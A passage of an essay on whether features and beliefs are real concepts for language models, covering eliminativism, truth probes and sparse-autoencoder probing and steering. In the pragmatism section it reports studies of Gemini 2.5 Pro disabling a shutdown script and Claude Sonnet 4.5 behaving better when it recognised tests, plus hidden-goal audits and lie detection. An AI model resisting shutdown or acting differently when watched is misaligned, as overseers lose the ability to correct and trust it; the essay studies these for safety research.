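Kuhn and Lakatos both thought that counterexamples cannot overthrow a theory without a replacement. For Kuhn, scientists who reject a paradigm without adopting another have stopped doing that science. Lakatos held that no experiment overthrows a theory until a better one is available, and the ether theory's long survival after the Michelson-Morley experiment fits this view. Paul Feyerabend objected that, by this standard, scientists would never have to abandon a research programme, because a degenerating one might always recover. Lakatos accepted that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, provided they are honest about its record.

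Vulcan is an exception. By about 1909, after photographic searches during several eclipses, most astronomers had given up on it. They had no agreed explanation for Mercury's orbit until Einstein's general relativity in 1915, but admitting that was better than explaining the orbit with a planet that didn't exist. They could abandon Vulcan because it was a specific object that should have been visible in a definite region of the sky, so failing to find it was evidence against it.

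Some claims about features are like this. If the circle of weekdays also encoded the time of day, moving along it would change the hour. It didn't in the model that Gupta and colleagues tested, so we can drop the claim for that model without knowing what the gaps between the days are for. We can also reject a universal claim without having a rival. The hollowed cube showed that Euler's formula was false of solids in general before anyone had a better theorem, and an onion representation likewise shows that not every network gives every feature its own direction.

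The concept of a feature is much less vulnerable to counterexamples. It does not imply that any particular search should succeed, and researchers kept it when they moved from neurons to directions and then to subspaces. Even parameter decomposition keeps it, with a new definition. Anomalies have changed what researchers say about features, but researchers are unlikely to abandon the concept without a rival, because they would still need some way to describe what a network has picked up from its input.

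## Should researchers keep saying that language models have beliefs?

The concept of belief is much older than the concept of a feature, and philosophers were arguing that we should abandon it, even for people, long before anyone applied it to language models.

### A theory that could be false

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that everyday talk of beliefs, desires and fears is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. It has laws, and they look rather like the laws of physics:

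- If a net force $f$ acts on a body of mass $m$, the body accelerates at $f/m$.
- If someone wants $p$, believes that $q$ would bring about $p$, and can bring about $q$, then they do so, unless they have conflicting desires or a plan they prefer.

The physical law relates numbers and the psychological one relates propositions. Philosophers therefore call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes.

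A theory can be as wrong as the caloric theory was, and Churchland thought folk psychology had a poor record. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how infants learn before they have language. He also argued that it has hardly improved since Sophocles and that people apply it to fewer things than they once did, since they used to explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Nor does it connect with chemistry, biology and neuroscience, which connect with one another.

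Functionalists reply that a belief is any internal state that plays the right role between perception and action, so no discovery about neurons could show that beliefs don't exist. Churchland answered that the same argument could have protected alchemy or the phlogiston theory. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. A defender could have redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as being in any state that makes a substance shine and melt easily, and then no discovery in chemistry would have counted against the theory.

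This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the concept of belief can't be refuted. Churchland's case for eliminating belief is weaker. Folk psychology may explain little about sleep because it is a theory of something else. And chemists gave up phlogiston only when they could explain burning without it, whereas no neuroscientist can yet predict from someone's neurons that she will go to the kitchen because she wants coffee and thinks there is some there. Churchland concluded only that elimination was a serious possibility.

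### Sixteen facts in a small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) pointed out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that replacing a theory does not always eliminate what it posits. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets without showing that there are no planets. A posit is eliminated, as caloric was, when the new theory contains nothing similar enough to identify it with. Ramsey and his colleagues admitted that what counts as "similar enough" is a judgement call.

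Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that something must have three properties to count as a belief, which they together call propositional modularity. Beliefs are separable, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs have meanings, and psychological laws can generalize about people who share a belief. Beliefs are also causes, and one may have an effect on a given occasion while another plays no part. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying about his night away. Folk psychology assumes that there is a right answer about which one he used.

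Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network that seemed to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units, one output unit and 73 adjustable numbers, including biases. Its inputs encoded short sentences, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the attribute. They trained it on 16 sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged two sentences it had not seen, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

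Many of Network A's weights and all four of its hidden units contribute to its answer that dogs have fur, and the same weights contribute to its other answers. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in the network's answer about cats. They also trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences was the extra belief. Both networks had stored the fact that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature that one could identify by describing their weights.

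They argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, but they did not claim that memory does work this way. Language models also spread what they have learned over many weights, so the argument applies to them at least as well.

Ramsey and colleagues argued against identifying a belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes "Dogs have fur". The pattern lasts only as long as its input, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A critic could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights produce every pattern, so one disposition can't be active while another is inactive.

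Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if networks turned out to contain a hidden code whose items could be separated, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one. A word processor has such a code. It may scatter a sentence over distant parts of a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the rest.

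Interpretability researchers have since found something similar for features, which can look scattered across neurons and still have their own directions. But those directions are in activations, which change with the input. Lasting beliefs would have to be in the weights, and Makelov and colleagues showed that we can't tell where a model had stored a fact even from a successful edit to the weights.

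### Does a cause have to be a separate part?

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, Egan laid out their argument in steps and rejected one of them. They infer that if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. That does not follow. The pressure in a balloon is spread over all the gas molecules inside it, and it can still burst the balloon. Ramsey and colleagues needed to show that a distributed representation cannot act as a cause, and they didn't try to.

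Egan also doubts that human beliefs are as separable as they seem in Henry's case. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, and that nobody can ring him. Egan cites a simple distributed network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which an experimenter can add or delete one representation at a time. In Egan's view, folk psychology makes no claim about how the brain realises beliefs, so no discovery about the brain's architecture could refute it.

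Egan is right about the faulty step, but Clouseau's case is harder to answer. If his beliefs about the hotel and the train are spread over the same weights, something still has to make it true that he used one and not the other. An experimenter could try to weaken each belief in turn and see whether he still suspects the butler. The test might fail, since he could fall back on the belief he hadn't used. But it lets researchers investigate part of the dispute by intervening, without first settling what a belief must be made of.

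Language agents pass the modular test easily. These programs use a language model to write down plans and observations in ordinary sentences and feed them back to the model later, so anyone can delete one sentence from an agent's notes and leave the others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires even by the standards of Jerry Fodor, who required an internal sentence for each. It acknowledges that some functionalists will disagree, because they want the internal workings to resemble ours more closely. Any such beliefs belong to the whole agent, so we learn nothing from them about what is in the language model's weights.

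### Tacit representation

Dennett thought that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour and need no matching internal structures. He quoted a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful prediction about the program, though no line of its code specified it. The tendency came from many rules working together.

Dennett calls this tacit representation, as opposed to explicit representation, in which some part of the system stands for the thing represented. He argued that not everything can be explicit. A chess player who looks up an explicit rule for how knights move must also know how to apply it. If applying each rule required looking up another, the lookups would never end, so at some point the system has to behave in the right way without consulting a rule.

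Lewis Smith uses this idea to argue against the assumption that a complete list of a model's features would reveal everything it knows. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a very deep search, the system may have no part that represents the reason. A bacterium behaves as if it aimed to reproduce, but nothing inside it represents that aim. Likewise, a model could pursue a goal or deceive people without having a feature for either.

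If Smith is right, failing to find a "belief" direction is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs. Churchland would call this the alchemist's defence again, and it would be if nothing could count against a tacit belief. But unconnected answers to related questions would count against one. A model that gave such answers would lack the pattern that belief requires in Dennett's sense, whatever was inside it.

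### Rewarding a probe for consistency

Other researchers look for explicit beliefs. An ordinary truth probe needs labelled examples, so it can only learn what its trainers already think is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turned each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$). They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they trained a probe $p$, which gives a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of:

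$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence, because without it a probe could output 0.5 for everything.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
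| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Probes trained this way were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, on average across six models and ten datasets. They also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues presented the method as a way to discover what a model knows, regardless of what it says.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found the weakness in 2023. Take any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Now suppose a probe gives $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Its loss is:

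$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\ 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0 = 0$$

This probe is perfectly consistent and confident but unrelated to truth, so we can't tell from a low loss which property a probe has found.

The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but a linear probe might still be unable to find it. For the property $h$, the probe has to give these outputs:

| | Text ends in "Yes" | Text ends in "No" |
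|---|---|---|
| $h = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h = 0$ | 0 | 1 |

If the activation carries $h$ and the answer as two separate signals, a linear probe adds a contribution from each. The scores on the two diagonals then have the same total, so the probe cannot make one pair high and the other low. It can succeed only if the network has already combined the two signals. A network that works out whether an answer is correct must do this for truth, because a correct answer is one that matches the facts. There is no obvious reason for it to do the same with the number of words.

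Yet networks seem to make some pointless combinations available. Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often picked up Alice's opinion. The Alice result is more worrying for a lie detector, because language models have to represent what many people think, and a statement and its negation get consistent, confident answers from each point of view.

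### Probes that trip over "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes trained on plain statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", also work on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". This is a very simple generalisation, since anyone who believes the plain statement should reject the negated one. They trained some probes by Burns's method and others by a supervised method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The supervised probes did about as well as chance on the negated statements, and sometimes worse. Probes trained by Burns's method could reach a low loss and still be inaccurate.

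How can a probe do worse than guesswork? Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. In several models, they found two directions related to truth. One, $g$, separates true from false in all statements. The other, $s$, does so in plain statements but has its sign reversed in negated ones. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $n$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation, we get:

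$$a = t\,g + t\,n\,s$$

For plain statements this is $t(g + s)$, so a probe trained only on them will tend to learn the direction $g + s$. On a negated statement, its score is:

$$(g + s)^\top (g - s)\,t = \big(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert s \rVert^2\big)\,t$$

If $g$ and $s$ have the same length, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $s$ is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. Training on both kinds fixes this by isolating $g$.

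Jayabahu's "truth" probe, which was trained only on conversations with allies, failed for the same reason. Both failures discredit the probes and the examples chosen to train them. The model may still have an internal state that tracks truth, and Bürger and colleagues' direction $g$ is a candidate.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state is a belief to the extent that it meets four standards.

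The first is accuracy. Beliefs can be false, but a state that is wrong about most of the easy facts a model has had ample opportunity to learn is probably not a belief about those facts. Coherence means that the state should follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly. If the model gives a 70% probability to rain and 60% to wind, it shouldn't give 80% to both. Burns's loss checks one small part of this, the relation between a statement and its negation.

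Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. If one direction tracks truth for statements about cities and an unrelated one does so for chemistry, we may have found two topic detectors. Finally, the model has to use the state, so changing it should change the model's output and behavior in a way that fits what the state is supposed to mean.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains what use involves for representations in general. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information to behave robustly with respect to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but if all you can do with it is mop up spilt milk, you aren't using it as a map. The map also carries information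 about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing you do with the map depends on that information.

A successful probe meets only the first of these conditions. Yetman argues that language models sometimes meet all four, but takes no position on whether the resulting representations are beliefs. A map-like representation of where cities are could help a model answer questions without being an attitude to any particular proposition.

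A belief should also respond to relevant evidence and to nothing else. Stefan Schouten and colleagues tested truth probes on statements that followed other sentences, some of which supported or contradicted them. The probes' scores changed with relevant context, but often also with irrelevant context, and the errors varied with the layer, the model and the kind of text. The researchers also moved a premise's activation along the truth direction and found evidence that this affected where the model placed a conclusion drawn from that premise. So there is some evidence that truth directions meet the standard of use, but their uniformity is much more doubtful.

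It isn't always clear how stable a probe's scores should be across prompts. If a prompt says that in the following story Paris is in Italy, a probe may score "Paris is in Italy" as true. The model might have changed its belief, or it might only be tracking what is true in the story. A probe that gives a single score for "true" cannot distinguish the two.

### Predicting decisions from one number

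Dennett's kind of belief needs a different test, based only on what a model says and decides. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether a single number can predict a model's responses to many different questions about the same uncertain fact.

The study tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the uncertain fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the uncertain fact was whether a particular player was one. In the third, the uncertain fact was which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

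For each case they collected 16 responses. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in matched sets, because the same choice can be put as a threshold, a bet or a pair of costs. If a bet wins $r$ points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, it pays on average to accept when the probability $z$ satisfies:

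$$rz - (1 - z) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad z > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With $r = 4$, the threshold is 20%. An instruction to screen when the probability is 20% or more should therefore lead to the same decision as an instruction to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model has one degree of belief $z$ about each case, and that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with it:

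$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question but not on the case. For example, if $\beta$ is 4 and the model's threshold is 20%, a belief of 30% gives about a 90% chance of "yes", and a belief of 10% gives about 4%. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could also vary with the case, a single number could encode any behaviour, much as Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps could match a network to any algorithm for its task.

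They fitted these relations on some cases. On new cases, they estimated $z$ from the probability reports alone and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which extends AUC to responses that aren't just yes or no (guessing still scores 0.5). For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60–90% of the variation in responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing a second hidden number or a more flexible curve made no detectable difference.

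The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the relations on two of the domains, or on two of the three ways of presenting a choice, and predicted decisions in the one left out. For the best models, these predictions still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. For those models, the numerical probability report alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive success of all the other responses combined.

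Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. People do this too, and it can be reasonable for anyone who dislikes risk. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but don't convert them into decisions as instructed.

### What a risk calculator would score

A simple calculator could pass this test. Suppose it works out a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and recommends screening when the risk is above a threshold you type in. One number, the risk, would predict all its decisions perfectly. If we don't want to say that the calculator believes anything, we can't say that a language model does on this evidence alone. Dennett would not object much to saying that the calculator has beliefs, since he was willing to attribute very simple ones to thermostats. The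 language models also do something harder than the calculator, because they reach their estimates from ordinary text in three unrelated domains, and nobody programmed the thresholds.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. They claim that describing capable models as having beliefs helps predict what the models do, and they limit this claim to single decisions about a yes/no fact. Conversations and long tasks might be different.

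The estimate that gets called a belief also belongs partly to the trained model and partly to a particular run of it. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a model could work out a new estimate each time instead of using one it already had. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. They could usually still predict a model's answers to some extent from its answers after *different* reasoning, but predictions from answers after the same reasoning were generally better. "Gemma believes that Jamie is the werewolf" is therefore often too simple, since another run may reach a different conclusion.

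None of the prompts gave the models a reason to mislead anyone, which limits what we can learn about deception from the study. If a model's reports and decisions agree, we can infer its belief from either. When the model lies, they may differ, and we then need to know which one still reflects the belief.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even a perfect list of a model's active features would not show which proposition the model represents, or whether the model believes it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active. It might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or be supposing it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes lead to very different behaviour.

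Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find a system's attitudes to propositions. Its long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of the most relevant things that an AI system believes, wants and supposes. Truth probes fall well short of this because the experimenter supplies the proposition and the probe scores it. A thought log would require finding the propositions too, including ones nobody thought to ask about. Researchers can discover SAE latents without choosing a topic in advance, but the labels usually name concepts ("deception", "Paris") rather than propositions.

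Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when it isn't using them. Egan likewise saw no reason why one account should cover both. In a neural network, the occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights. This answers part of Ramsey and colleagues' objection, because an activation pattern that is only a passing judgement doesn't need to last for years. The distinction doesn't resolve the harder part, which is whether the weights contain anything we could call one belief as opposed to another.

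The philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson's version allowed only the facts about Karl's behaviour. For people, Lewis's version remains a thought experiment. Interpretability researchers have all the physical facts about a model, since they can read every weight and activation, but they still don't know how to work out its beliefs from them. Smolin and Wilder have got further with Davidson's version, partly because they ask for less.

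Chalmers agrees with Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude, and expects that they will need refining. He proposes generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat would qualify, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers could then study a model's goals and its picture of the world without first deciding whether it is conscious. But if a thermostat qualifies, we learn little from the claim that a language model does too until we know which attitudes it has and how they affect what it does.

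### Which beliefs the evidence supports

The evidence looks contradictory only if "belief" means the same thing throughout.

| What "belief" means | Evidence for it in language models | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that predicts reports and decisions | One number predicts most of what capable models answer | Weaker models fit poorly, and separate runs can disagree |
| An internal state that tracks truth and affects output | Truth directions that survive negation, and some successful interventions | Probes that follow other properties or respond to irrelevant context |
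| A separate stored item for each proposition | Notes in language agents, which are outside the model | Nobody has found such items in a model's weights |

Researchers have good reason to keep using "belief" in the behavioural sense for capable models, if they specify the model, run and kinds of question they mean. Churchland's comparison with alchemy doesn't apply to this use, because the description can fail, as it does for the weaker models.

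Language models may still have beliefs in the internal sense. The failures of Burns's method and of probes on negated statements count against those probes and show how easily a researcher can mistake Alice's opinion for the model's, but they are not evidence that models lack any state that tracks truth. Even so, researchers should not call a probe's output "what the model believes" on the basis of accuracy alone, when the probe has yet to meet the other three standards.

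The separable beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues describe have the least support. If folk psychology requires beliefs to be separable, then language models probably don't have beliefs, and perhaps people don't either. But Egan gives good reasons to think folk psychology requires less.

The behavioural sense of belief is usually not enough to support a claim that a model lied, because lying means saying something that departs from what one believes. One way to support such a claim is to give the model the same facts in a setting where it has no incentive to mislead, and record its answers and bets. If these agree with one another but conflict with what the model told the user, it probably had the right answer available. Intervening on a truth direction in both settings could then help show whether the model was using that answer when it told the user something else.

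## Is usefulness a good enough reason to keep a concept that may not be real?

Attributing beliefs to a capable model helps predict its decisions, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a belief. Pragmatists would judge the rest of interpretability the same way, by what researchers can do with a concept or method. They are willing to leave open whether the things it describes exist.

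### The pragmatists' case

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now start with a practical goal, such as finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, and on which success would be good evidence of progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

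Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs worked no better here than an ordinary steering vector.

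The DeepMind team didn't need to look at activations in its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

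The team also changed strategy because they were disappointed. They had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few active latents. Looking back, they thought they had learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything.

Like van Fraassen, a pragmatist can use a concept without believing it is real. But van Fraassen wanted a theory to be right about everything observable, and a proxy task checks only a small part of what can be observed.

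### Classifying text with latents

Suppose an SAE's latents are the features a network really uses. A probe that combines a few of them should then be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that can use every number in the activation. The probe built on latents should therefore cope better with scarce data, wrong labels or unfamiliar text.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder latents improve classification on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, that used the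 model's activations directly.

Trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best could have made SAEs win by luck, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores highest on validation data, then measured that method on separate test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option made the average result slightly worse. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. With wrong training labels, an SAE probe also showed no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

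On eight tasks, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for example by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. In one case, Kantamneni and colleagues traced the failure to a single latent, whose automatic description was "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent seems to track an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

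Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text won 19.6% of the time against the same baselines. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni's team writes that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

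In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team as Nanda, reported a similar result on a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources as a harder test. Some of the harder prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with an alarming text, such as repeat it in capital letters.

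An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the harder test. No single latent was accurate enough, even on the training data. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the harder ones, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on the harder test, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

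After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues point out that the result has more than one explanation. Gemma may have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE missed, or it may have no such concept, in which case the SAE was right not to find one and the ordinary probe was combining many concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect list of a model's true features might improve probes only slightly. Their results are good evidence that SAEs were not the best tool for classification, but much weaker evidence that the latents are not real.

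### Steering with latents

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

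$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the question scores zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
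| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAE latents did poorly at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the latents' own labels, which might have been expected to favour SAEs. Using labelled examples to choose each latent made detection much better but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A direction's usefulness for one task is therefore poor evidence that it will be useful for another.

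Counting words detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods did, without using the model's activations. A high score on a task this easy is little evidence that a method has found a feature of the network.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels at least partly caused the SAEs' poor results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. For several of the forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did, though not as well as prompting.

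This supports giving up many of the old labels before giving up the latents. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, and someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find one. They also say that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so use of a single strength probably doesn't explain the improvement.

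Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for checking what a latent does, not for use in products. Successful steering wouldn't show that the SAE had found the network's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs performed almost as well as trained ones on several practical tasks.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

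SAEs are easier to justify when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Before running their main comparison, Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Any probe could have exploited this difference, so the researchers removed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed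 from about 25% of the labels.

The researchers later tried logistic regression and found that it could have led to both discoveries. But they had made the discoveries first with an SAE, and the infrastructure for describing latents already existed.

The grammar latent also did better than the other classifiers on the mislabelled sentences, but this is less impressive than it sounds. On a yes/no task, a classifier gets a mislabelled sentence right exactly when it disagrees with the label. All the classifiers were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

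Nanda's team still recommends SAEs for exploration. One of its examples is an exercise in which SAEs helped researchers look for a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team notes that participants had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, which might not work in a real case.

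### When success on a proxy does not carry over

In reply to Nanda's team, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations for that success under which the method would still fail at the real goal.

Subtracting the direction for test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. The model may behave this way when it doesn't suspect a test. But the direction may also contain something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. Nanda and colleagues mention this second possibility but doubt it. Researchers would need to know more about what the direction represents to rule it out, so the pragmatists' best example depends partly on a question they had hoped to leave open.

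How much it matters whether a set of latents is the right one depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification requires the least and editing individual pieces of knowledge the most. To see why, suppose that a network has separate features for deception, $d$, and role-play, $r$, but an SAE learns two mixtures of them:

$$u = d + r, \qquad v = d - r$$

A linear probe can still recover deception exactly, because $d = (u + v)/2$. An alarm built on the wrong latents would work perfectly. Now suppose that the model is deceiving someone without role-playing, so $d = 1$, $r = 0$, and both latents are 1. A researcher who takes $u$ for the deception feature and sets it to zero is left with:

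$$d = \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad r = \frac{0 - 1}{2} = -0.5$$

Half the deception remains, and the edit has changed the role-play feature too.

Joshi and colleagues also say that SAE probes fail on unfamiliar text because the right latents weren't identified. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary probes did better without identifying any latents. Smith and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstructions lose information, which probably contributed to the failure.

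*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested Anthropic's claims that SAE latents are interpretable and that researchers can steer models with them. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, researchers set a latent for "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, Claude then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

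Anthropic's models are closed, so Ronge and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was fragile and depended on the layer, strength and context. Some latents activated in unexpected ways, and latents for similar themes were hard to tell apart. Their test relies on different models learning similar features, so some of these problems may be specific to Llama or its SAEs.

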